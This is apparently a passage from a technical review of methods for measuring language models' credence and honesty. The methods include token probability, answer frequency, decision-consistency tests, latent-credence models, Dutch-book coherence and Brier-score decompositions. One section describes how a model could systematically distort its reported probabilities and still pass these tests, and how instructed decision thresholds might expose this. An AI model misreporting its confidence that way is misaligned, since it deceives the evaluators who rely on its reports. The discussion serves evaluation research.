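A test of honesty would naturally measure token probability in the prompt where the model stated its confidence, but that prompt favours the answer the model gave there. Kim and Kang compared that answer with the one the same model gave to the same question under a different prompt. The first answer's token probability was 0.187 higher on average than the second's when both were measured in the prompt that had produced the first, but the two were almost equal when measured after the bare question. A model that always writes the most likely next word will tend to choose answers with high token probabilities in the prompt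 it is given, whatever its credence.

Stated confidence also depended on wording. On trivia questions, Kim and Kang supplied correct answers in different forms and asked only for the probability that each was correct. Confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of an answer than for another accepted form. Across all the question sets, confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Two names for one answer should get the same credence, so some of the disagreement between the measures comes from each depending on the wording as well as the proposition.

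### Agreement on images the model couldn't see

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two vision-language models with about 2 billion parameters each. The models identified the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options, and then repeated the task with the photographs blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded. On the original photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49. Its average token probability, which Ferdous calls internal confidence, had an AUROC of 0.92.

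That contrast rests on a single wrong answer, because the model identified 99 of the 100 dishes. The AUROC therefore depends entirely on how that answer's score ranked among the others. The study's bootstrap intervals can't correct for this, because they resample the same hundred results, which include no other mistakes.

The degraded photographs are better evidence. After severe loss of resolution, which caused eight errors, the AUROCs were 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.95 for token probability. After severe motion blur, with seven errors, they were 0.57 and 0.96. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, so it could hardly have tracked the errors. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a usable confidence figure.

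On the darkest photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell to 22%, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87 and its average token probability had dropped by only 0.057. The two measures were close to each other and far above accuracy. If the model was that sure of its answers, both measured its credence correctly and its credence was too high. The measures could also have agreed by coincidence or because of a shared fault, without either reflecting the model's credence.

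### Larger models

The near-zero correlations and the twofold difference in resolution come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the vision results come from models with about 2 billion. The effect of context is supported by a wider range of models, because Kim and Kang repeated that part of their study on four larger ones, including one with 72 billion parameters, and found a clear shift in each on all four question sets.

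Larger models' stated confidence can be much more informative. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.103 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with accuracies of 0.760 and 0.827. A model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence would get a Brier score equal to Murphy's uncertainty term, which is 0.182 for Claude and 0.143 for Gemini. Claude therefore improved on this constant by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040. The small Qwen models improved on it by 0.031, though on different questions and after adjustment. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the constant, with a Brier score of 0.367 against 0.247.

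How well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy can depend as much on the task as on the model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six prominent models judged the age of an answer's author. Only Claude Fable 5 stated significantly higher confidence when it was right, and the correlation was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did well on *ConfidenceBench*, was more confident when it was wrong.

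These results compare stated confidence with correctness, so they don't show how well it agrees with another measure. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, came closer to testing this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how close in meaning a model's reasoning was to each candidate answer, and separately estimated whether the candidates included the right answer. Stated confidence added information about correctness beyond these two measures in only 6 of 18 settings. This doesn't necessarily mean that it contradicted them in the other 12, because it would also have added nothing if it had duplicated them.

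Answer frequency can be as uninformative in large models as stated confidence is in small ones. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had an average answer agreement of 0.94 on 48 graduate-level science questions, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each repeated its few mistakes on a 77-question law school admission test in all five samples. If answer frequency is near 1 for almost every question, it can't correlate strongly with any measure that varies. So although Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models respond more coherently, answer frequency in those models may not match the other measures.

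Training can also make two measures agree on some subjects but not others. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual question right. On questions like those in training, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. In other domains, their confidence followed how concentrated their answers were on one option. An evaluator who compared stated confidence with answer frequency only in those other domains might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation, even though the model had learned to report something close to its answer frequency.

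Developers publish some relevant tests in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of whether the model invents facts or inputs, accepts false premises or gives in to pressure. The card includes calibration in honesty and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty. An outside evaluator can use the faithfulness scores described earlier to compare this uncertainty with answer frequency.

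## Testing whether many responses fit one credence

Two measures of a model's confidence can disagree because of noise even when both reflect the same credence, and they can agree because they share a fault. An evaluator can learn more by collecting several kinds of response to the same cases and testing whether a single credence per case could explain them all.

### What a decision adds to a report

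Yamin and colleagues begin with a model's reported probabilities and its decisions. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision shouldn't help predict the outcome once that probability is known.

Suppose a model reports a 60% chance of heart disease for each of 200 patients, 120 of whom have it. In separate conversations, the model then decides whether to diagnose each patient with the disease.

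| Decision | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 100 | 80 |
| Rule out | 100 | 40 |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, yet the model distinguished between the two groups when it made its decisions. An agent that really had a credence of 0.6 in every case might diagnose a random half of the patients, but then about 60 in each group would have the disease.

The condition is that, among cases with the same report, decisions must be independent of outcomes:

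Pr(decision | report, outcome) = Pr(decision | report)

An evaluator can test whether a model's responses fit one credence without knowing how the model values a correct diagnosis or a missed one. The expected value of an action depends on the model's credence that the patient is sick and on how much it values the action if the patient is sick and if the patient is healthy. Suppose those values are the same for every patient, and the model has the same credence for a sick patient as for a healthy one. Each action then has the same expected value for both patients, so the model will be no more likely to diagnose the sick patient than the healthy one, whatever those values are.

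The agent doesn't have to be perfectly rational either. Yamin and colleagues assume only that it picks the probabilities *q* of its actions to maximise

Σ *q*(*a*) × (expected value of *a*) − *C*(*q*)

where *C* is a convex cost that makes the agent spread its choices or stay close to a habit. Agents of this kind include those that choose partly at random and those that hedge against several possible sets of preferences. The condition also holds for agents with the aversion to risk and loss that psychologists find in people.

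The assumption that values are the same for every patient is a strong one. A doctor might test an older patient more readily because a missed diagnosis would do more harm. Since age also predicts disease, the doctor's decisions would then help predict the outcome even if the reported probabilities were honest. Yamin and colleagues accept this. They argue that we can't tell such preferences from beliefs by observing behaviour, so they count anything in a decision that predicts the outcome as part of the belief.

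### Choices that rise with the report

An agent that reports random numbers and makes random decisions meets the first condition, because its decisions give no information about the outcome. The second condition therefore requires the reports to guide the decisions.

With two actions, this means the share of patients the model diagnoses must not fall as its reported probability rises. A third option, such as deferring the decision, complicates the test, because the model may properly defer most often when its reported probability is in the middle of the range. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a number *d*, its value if the patient has the disease minus its value if the patient doesn't. The average of *d* over the model's choices must not fall as the reported probability rises.

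For example, let *d* be 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the disease out.

| Report | Diagnose | Defer | Rule out | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 |

Deferral rises and then falls, but the average rises throughout, so the choices pass. The evaluator doesn't know the real values of *d*, so a computer searches for values between 0 and 1 that make the average rise by as much as possible at every step. The agent fails only if no values make the average rise throughout, so the test is lenient.

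Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that can be tested from reports, decisions and outcomes alone. If both hold, some near-rational agent that believed its own reports would have produced the same data.

### Results on four diagnostic tasks

They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The diagnostic tasks for structural heart disease and diabetes used real patient data, and those for fever and colic in children used probability networks built by a paediatric expert. Each model saw 200 cases per task five times and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

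All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, because the decision carried statistically detectable information about the outcome beyond what was in the report. To measure how much the decision added, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the outcome from the report alone and another to predict it from both. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15% for Llama. The 95% interval for the reduction was entirely above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, four of them on heart disease.

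In the second test, nine combinations clearly passed. Six more, including all four on diabetes, were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way but didn't rise clearly at every step. Only Llama on fever violated the condition, by a small margin.

The failures in the first test persisted after the researchers recalibrated the reports against known outcomes, so poor calibration doesn't explain them. Noise might explain some of them. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, a model's reports typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that one patient has a disease and 0.5 that another does, but reports 0.6 for both. It will diagnose the first patient more often, so its decisions will add information that the noisy reports lost, even though the model withheld nothing. Averaging several reports for each patient would have revealed the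 difference.

Separate conversations could have the same effect. Yamin and colleagues asked for the report and the decision in separate conversations so that neither would influence the other. But if a model's credence depends partly on its reasoning in a particular conversation, as the branching experiment suggested, the report and the decision may honestly reflect two slightly different credences. Failing the first test therefore shows that one report is an incomplete summary of what the model can use, but not that the report was insincere.

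### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder treat each of a model's responses as a noisy sign of a *latent credence*, *z*, a single unobserved number between 0 and 1 for each case. They estimate *z* from some of the responses and check how well it predicts the others.

For each case, the model gave 16 responses in separate conversations. Three were about probability: a number, a choice among five ranges and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. One decision came with no further instructions. The remaining 12 presented four decision thresholds in three equivalent ways. The 20% threshold, for instance, appeared in these forms:

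- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- treat a missed case as four times as costly as an unnecessary screening
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise

The probability of choosing to act depends on *z* through the equation

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *z* / (1 − *z*). The slope *β* is always positive, so a higher credence always makes action more likely, and a steeper slope makes the decision less random. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(*z*) = −*α*/*β*.

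If *β* = 4 and *α* = 5.5, that point is at a credence of about 0.20. The model will act about 90% of the time at a credence of 0.30 and about 4% of the time at 0.10.

The stated probability follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, with an average of *z* and a precision *φ*. With *z* = 0.30 and *φ* = 20, the model's reports would average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A similar equation covers the phrases and the ranges. Once *z* is fixed, the 16 responses must be independent, so *z* has to account for any dependence among them.

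Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease, games of Werewolf and predictions of social science experiments). They fitted the equations separately for each model and domain on about two-thirds of the cases. On cases kept back for testing, they estimated *z* from the three probability responses and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability responses.

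They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Concordance extends AUROC to responses with more than two values, and guessing scores 0.5. It was about 0.80 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for the weakest. For the capable models, the predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the responses.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the equations carried over to new settings. They fitted a version with shared parameters to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted choices in the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted choices in the third. The best models' choices remained highly predictable, but predictions for the weaker models got significantly worse.

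In the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other responses combined. For example, if the other responses together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, because chance is 0.50. This is much more encouraging than the near-zero correlations between measures in small models. But the stated probabilities here were about patients, players and experiments, so the result doesn't show that a strong model's confidence in its own answers is an equally good measure.

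Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one, which made almost no difference to the predictions. The second number should have improved them if a strong model's words depended on one quantity and its choices on another, and the two quantities ranked cases differently.

They also ran a version of Yamin and colleagues' first test, using the latent credence in place of a single report. For highly capable models, the decisions held little remaining information about the outcome, averaging less than 5% in relative terms. We would expect this if noise in single reports caused much of the earlier failure. But the comparison favors the latent credence, because the researchers estimated it from all 16 responses, including the decision under test. The two studies also mostly used different models and tasks.

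A realist can raise a different objection, that a model's 16 responses might fit a single number even if no single internal state produced them. Old age and diabetes both make kidney disease more likely, and the model might work out each response afresh from such facts. The responses would then fit one number because they had the same inputs. This makes no difference to an interpretationist, since the number still predicts what the model will do. A realist would need to find an internal state and show that altering it shifts the reports and the decisions together.

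### Framing effects in weaker models

The fitted equations also give the credence at which a model switches from one action to the other. If the model follows its instructions exactly, that credence should be 0.20 in all three versions of the 20% decision.

GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to this among the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail. The switching points of the other two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, depended on how the prompt presented the decision. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. For example, a model with a credence of 0.25 that a patient has a disease might screen the patient when told to use a 20% threshold, but decline a 4:1 bet that the patient has the disease.

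Under Smolin and Wilder's method, that refusal can still be informative. If the model reliably accepts the bet at credences above 0.35 and declines it below, its choices track its credence, and only the switching point is wrong. An evaluator who took the refusal literally would instead infer a credence below 0.20 and conclude that the model had contradicted itself. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities, so turning a belief into a number or a bet distorts it differently each time.

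The strongest model's responsiveness contrasts with RiskEval, where penalties barely changed how often models abstained. But RiskEval's task was different because models had to judge whether their own answers were right. Declining to answer a question may also go against their training in a way that declining to screen a patient doesn't.

### Probabilities that should add up

Other tests compare a model's probabilities with one another, so they require neither decisions nor an answer key. The simplest checks whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, a requirement included in Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion.

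In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied this test to 480 pairs of questions, such as whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. For Qwen3.8-27B, the two token probabilities added up to only 0.74 on average, and in 196 pairs the model gave "no" the higher probability for both the statement and its negation. When the model stated its probabilities as numbers, the sums averaged 1.05. If both measures were the same coherent credence plus random noise, both averages would be close to 1. At least one measure is therefore biased, and because the averages miss 1 in opposite directions, an evaluator can't use the same correction for both.

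The *law of iterated expectation* (or, for the probability of an event, the law of total probability) relates a probability to the probabilities under each possible answer to another question. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives an example in which several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One source is a newspaper that is either careful or careless.

| If the newspaper is | Probability of this | Probability that the plant closes | Product |
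|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.258 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| Careless | 0.742 | 0.374 | 0.278 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.307 |

A model that gives these four probabilities should put the chance of closure at about 0.307 when asked directly. If it answers 0.40, that answer is inconsistent with the four probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on their medical tasks, using an extra fact about each patient in place of the newspaper. The language models were typically much more inconsistent than statistical models trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently the best, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

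Potash's results for seven newer models are better. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own combined figures by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Part of this success is arithmetic, because some of Potash's questions supplied every probability needed to calculate the answer, and a model that calculates correctly every time will be coherent whatever it believes. Questions that described reliability only in words, such as "almost always correct", are more relevant to credence. The gaps were larger on the hardest of these questions, especially for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

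Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. Suppose a model's direct answer is 0.06 above its combined figure in one wording and 0.04 and 0.02 below it in the others. The gaps average zero, so the model is unstable but not systematically incoherent. Gaps of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 in the same direction would be a lasting inconsistency, which averaging can't remove. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, and their answers varied about equally between wordings. But Gemini had a clear lasting inconsistency, while GLM's was smaller and could have been zero.

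The lasting gaps varied from question to question and had little common direction, so no fixed correction would remove them. They were still useful as a warning, because in every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the true probability. This is partly automatic, since if two figures are far apart, at least one must be far from the true probability.

### Dutch books

The individual rules all follow from a more general requirement, which is that an agent's probabilities should not lead it to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Such a set is called a *Dutch book*. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if an event happens, at a price equal to its probability for the event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes an agent that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. It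 will pay 1.1 units for the two tickets and get back 1, so it loses 0.1 whichever outcome happens.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if it allows no Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit. A single search for a guaranteed profit can therefore check every rule of probability at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked.

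In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return the next day, and 0.8167 to the combined range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges from the model and sell it a third of a ticket on the combined range. The payouts would cancel, leaving a certain profit of a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011.

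The profit also equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of a change is the largest move in any one probability. This meaning is more useful for measuring credence. Here, raising each part by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 would be enough.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 stock-date pairs, with each question in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a model could be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example if it were certain that every stock would rise by 150% tomorrow.

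Even gpt-oss-120b became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the user added irrelevant remarks. Incoherence rose most when the user said they didn't know but guessed around 70%, and when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock. The model's incoherence seems to come from treating each question as a separate problem. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts.

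### Separate conversations

The results depend heavily on whether a model can see its other answers. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, gpt-oss-120b's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Filbry and colleagues found something similar with forecasting questions. In separate conversations, the probabilities from three models broke the rules in more than half of the 30 scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% and Gemma 4 31B in only one scenario. (These are counts of violations, which don't show how large each one was.)

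Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. If so, the single-conversation result is weak evidence of a stable credence. A model that has just written 0.6 for rain can write 0.4 for no rain by subtraction, even if the 0.6 was arbitrary. Asking the questions in separate conversations better tests whether the model uses the same credence for each.

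But if credences belong to conversations rather than to the trained weights, inconsistent answers in separate conversations may be no more irrational than a disagreement between two people. The branching experiment suggested that the weights and the conversation both contribute to a model's credences. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes de Finetti's theorem as a test for language models, recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role. An evaluator should likewise keep the system prompt and the evidence the same across conversations. Any remaining inconsistency then comes from the question or from chance, and the evaluator can repeat each question to measure how much is chance.

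### Credences without coherence

A strict reading of de Finetti's theorem suggests that an incoherent agent has no credences, because no probability distribution fits its answers. People would fail that standard too. Smolin and Wilder point out that human judgements contradict one another and vary with a question's framing, yet we still explain what people do by their beliefs. Yamin and colleagues allow that an agent can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. Their conditions require only that a report summarise what the agent uses in its decisions.

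Andrews and Sarkar add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match its beliefs. Incoherent reports could come from incoherent credences that the model reports honestly, or from coherent credences that it reports badly. In the second case, the guaranteed profit sets a minimum for the reporting error. Mistral Small's average profit of 0.199 means that, for a typical set of 14 reports, any coherent set of credences must differ from at least one report by about 0.2 or more. The test can't show which report is wrong or whether the model's credences are coherent.

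An evaluator can tolerate more incoherence when checking for a large error than for a small one. In the earlier kidney example, the model's answers to a question and its opposite implied credences of 0.64 and 0.55 in the disease. From these, an evaluator can conclude that a stated 95% is much too high, but can't tell whether a stated 60% is honest. If the two answers had implied 0.9 and 0.2, there would be little point in asking what the model's credence was.

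### Misreports that pass the tests

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still satisfy both of their conditions. A model could do this with a simple rule, such as doubling the odds of disease whenever a user asks for a probability. A credence of 0.20 would then become a report of 33%, and a credence of 0.40 would become 57%.

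Each report still corresponds to exactly one credence, so the model's decisions add no information once the report is known. Higher reports go with higher credences, so its choices still rise with its reports, as they should. The latent credence would predict its behaviour just as well as before, because Smolin and Wilder's equations take their scale from the stated probability. The estimate of *z* would be 0.57 instead of 0.40, and a different value of *α* would compensate for the shift. The reports could even be coherent, if the model answered related questions like an honest forecaster who thought the disease was more common.

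The instructed thresholds offer a way to detect this model. If it is told to screen patients with at least a 20% chance of disease and it acts on its real credence, it will start screening when it reports 33%. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the fitted switching points were close to the instructed ones, which is some evidence against a distortion that affects only its reported probabilities. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because weaker models' switching points also moved with the framing. A model that inflated its probabilities and based its decisions on the inflated figures would show no mismatch.

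## Splitting confidence error into credence error and reporting error

An evaluator who trusts a credence measure can use it to work out how much of a model's overconfidence lies in its beliefs and how much in its reports. Let *s* be the model's stated confidence in an answer, *b* its credence, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

*s* − *y* = (*s* − *b*) + (*b* − *y*)

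because the two *b*s cancel. The reporting error is *s* − *b* and the credence error is *b* − *y*.

The credence error on a single answer means little, since a model with a reasonable credence of 0.7 will be off by −0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Averages over many answers are more useful. If a model states a confidence of 0.9, has a credence of 0.7 and is right 60% of the time, its average overconfidence of 0.3 consists of a reporting error of 0.2 and a credence error of 0.1.

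Averages can still hide errors that cancel out. Squaring the errors prevents this, but it adds a third part to the split.

### The cross term

Writing E for the average over answers, the squared version is

E[(*s* − *y*)²] = E[(*s* − *b*)²] + E[(*b* − *y*)²] + 2E[(*s* − *b*)(*b* − *y*)]

The left side is the Brier score of the stated confidence. For the model above, the parts are as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
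|---|---|---|
| Brier score of stated confidence | 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² | 0.33 |
| Reporting | (0.9 − 0.7)² | 0.04 |
| Credence | 0.6 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0)² | 0.25 |
| Cross term | 2 × (0.9 − 0.7) × (0.7 − 0.6) | 0.04 |

The cross term can't be attributed to either error alone. It is positive here because both errors are in the same direction, so the square of their sum, 0.3, is larger than the sum of the squares of 0.2 and 0.1. If the model began reporting its credence honestly, its score would improve by 0.08, from 0.33 to 0.25. If its credence fell to 0.6 instead and it kept adding 0.2, it would state 0.8 and score 0.28, an improvement of 0.05. The share of the penalty attributed to reporting therefore depends on which error the evaluator imagines correcting first.

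When the credence and reporting errors are in opposite directions, the cross term is negative. A model that has a credence of 0.9, states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21, which is 0.04 for reporting plus 0.25 for credence minus 0.08 for the cross term.

Most of the 0.25 in the table isn't a fault in the model's credence. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides the expected Brier score into miscalibration, information that the prediction leaves out, and uncertainty that would remain with that information. Miscalibration accounts for only (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 here. The split of the other 0.24 depends on what the model could have known. If it had enough information to tell which half of its answers had a 90% chance of being right and which half had a 30% chance, 0.09 would be neglected information and 0.15 would be unavoidable.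 If nothing distinguished the answers, all 0.24 would be unavoidable.

The cross term vanishes if, in each group of answers with the same stated confidence and the same credence, the share that are right equals the credence. Then *b* − *y* averages zero within each group, and since *s* − *b* is constant there, the product averages zero too. This condition requires the credence to be calibrated and the stated confidence to add no information about correctness once the credence is known.

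A measure of credence can be calibrated and still be a poor benchmark for stated confidence. Suppose a model's measured credence is 0.5 for every answer and half the answers are right, but it states 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.1 whenever it is wrong. The Brier score of its statements is 0.01, which splits into 0.16 for reporting error, 0.25 for credence error and a cross term of −0.40. An evaluator who looked only at the reporting error would conclude that the model seriously misreports its confidence, although its statements were far more accurate than its measured credences. A better explanation is that the measure missed information the model had.

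The condition that removes the cross term also limits how useful the simpler split is. When the condition holds, the model's credence is already calibrated, so any calibration error is in the report. An evaluator who suspects both kinds of error should expect a cross term and report it separately.

### Why calibration errors don't add up

Studies of confidence more often report expected calibration error than squared error. For each group of answers with similar stated confidence,

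|average *s* − accuracy| ≤ |average *s* − average *b*| + |average *b* − accuracy|

The two sides are equal only if the credence error and the reporting error don't have opposite signs. For the model that has a credence of 0.9, states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.4. Subtracting the credence gap from the total gap also doesn't reliably give the reporting gap. If the total gap is 0.3 and the credence gap is 0.1, the reporting gap could be 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the direction of the credence error.

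Even the inequality holds only if the evaluator uses the same groups throughout. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in each of twenty answers, but states 0.6 for the ten wrong answers and 0.4 for the ten right ones. Grouped by credence, the answers show no calibration error, because half of them are right. The average reporting gap is 0.1, so under the inequality the calibration error of the stated confidence should be at most 0.1. When the answers are grouped by stated confidence, that error is 0.6.

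Grouping can also hide errors. Suppose a group contains ten answers stated at 0.6, of which eight are right, and ten stated at 0.8, of which six are right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.7, so the group shows no gap, although the model is off by 0.2 in each half. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the calibration error measured with groups is never larger than the true error. For an image classifier, they found that the usual 15 groups gave an error of about 0.02 when the true error was at least twice that.

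The number of groups that answers are sorted into can change how two measures compare. On the 842 questions that had every measure, Ghosh and colleagues found nearly equal calibration errors for stated confidence and the probe using ten groups. With 15 groups, the errors were 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.050 for the probe. An evaluator who treated the probe as the model's credence would find the credence and the report about equally well calibrated with ten groups, but the credence clearly worse with 15.

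### One stated confidence, four verdicts

Signed averages avoid these problems, but they depend entirely on the credence measure. Suppose a model that states 90% confidence is right 65% of the time, and four measures of its credence give different values.

| Credence measure | Value | Reporting error | Credence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Answer frequency | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
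| Bets | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probe | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The two errors in every row add up to the same overconfidence of 0.25. If token probability measures credence, the model's credence is far above its accuracy, and its stated confidence is slightly below its credence. If the probe measures credence, the model's credence exactly matches its accuracy, and all the overconfidence comes from reporting. The model's statements and the answer key give no reason to prefer one row over another.

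Real measurements differ in the same way. Gani and colleagues scored how decisive DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded in each step of its reasoning on olympiad mathematics problems, and the average was 0.834. Its average confidence was 0.734 when measured by resampling the steps and 0.763 when measured by combining token probabilities with the model's internal states, so the model sounded too sure by either measure. Token probabilities alone gave 0.909, which would mean it sounded too cautious.

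The value of that last measure is partly arbitrary. It averages the negative log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, which have no upper limit, so the researchers divided by 8 and capped the result at 1. If no values had reached the cap, dividing by 9 would have given about 0.81, and the model would have appeared to exaggerate its confidence slightly instead of understating it. The measure can still rank steps by confidence, but the gap between it and the decisiveness score doesn't usefully measure reporting error.

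Answer frequency can reverse the verdict without any change of method. Sarfati and colleagues ran the forecasting model EF-8B ten times on each of 296 questions at a series of temperatures. Between temperatures of 0.2 and about 1.6, its stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%, but the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. If that share were the model's credence, the model would understate its credence by about 0.16 at the lowest temperature and overstate it by about 0.20 at the highest. (This is only approximate, because the stated figure averages over all the answers and not just the most common one.)

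Sometimes the direction of the reporting error is stable and only its size is in doubt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that stated confidence exceeded token probability in all 22 combinations of model and prompt it tested, and still did for every model when the researchers reworded the request. The size of the gap is less certain because a different prompt can change a token probability by more than 0.5.

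### Measures fitted to the answer key

The probe's row has a zero because the probe was fitted to the answer key. As with the correctness probes described earlier, this makes the average reading match the model's accuracy, so the average credence error is close to zero whatever the model believes. All the average overconfidence then counts as reporting error.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show more generally that, under any proper scoring rule, the best after-the-fact correction replaces each score with the actual frequency of the outcome among cases with that score. This removes all miscalibration. Temperature scaling usually can't do so because it adjusts only one constant, but it moves the probabilities in the same direction.

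An evaluator may mistake this for a discovery about the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes the poor stated confidence of small models as a "readout failure", in which an internal signal exists but isn't reflected in the confidence the model states. The activations may well contain useful information, but as with EF-8B, calibrated readings from a fitted probe are equally compatible with sincere overconfidence.

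A measure fitted to the model's statements has the opposite bias. Smolin and Wilder's latent credence takes its scale from the reported probabilities, so an evaluator who used it in the split would find almost no average reporting error and would attribute the overconfidence to the model's beliefs. Neither result is evidence about where the error lies, because the fitting procedure determined both in advance.

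### Noise that looks like misreporting

A noisy credence measure can make an honest model look dishonest even if the measure is unbiased. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of many answers and always states 60%. Suppose also that answer frequency is a perfect measure except for sampling error, and the evaluator draws ten samples per question. The share of matching samples has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. Sampling error alone therefore produces a root-mean-square gap of √0.024, or about 0.155, between that share and the stated 0.6. The average absolute gap is about 0.12.

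The noise also distorts the other parts of the squared split. If the model is right 60% of the time, its Brier score of 0.24 should come entirely from the credence part. With the noisy measure, the evaluator would get 0.024 for reporting, 0.264 for credence and −0.048 for the cross term. These still add up to 0.24, so the evaluator can't tell from the total that the parts are wrong.

Weather forecasters face the same problem when they run a simulation several times and use the share of runs with rain as a probability. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, describes a correction that carries over directly. If *i* of *m* samples match the answer, the corrected squared gap is

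(*s* − *i*/*m*)² − *i*(*m* − *i*) / (*m*²(*m* − 1))

Suppose the model states 0.6 and four of ten samples match. The raw squared gap is 0.04, the correction is 24/900 = 0.027, and the corrected gap is 0.013. If five match, the corrected gap is 0.010 − 0.028 = −0.018. Negative values are necessary because they balance the positive ones, so the corrected gap for this honest model averages zero over many questions.

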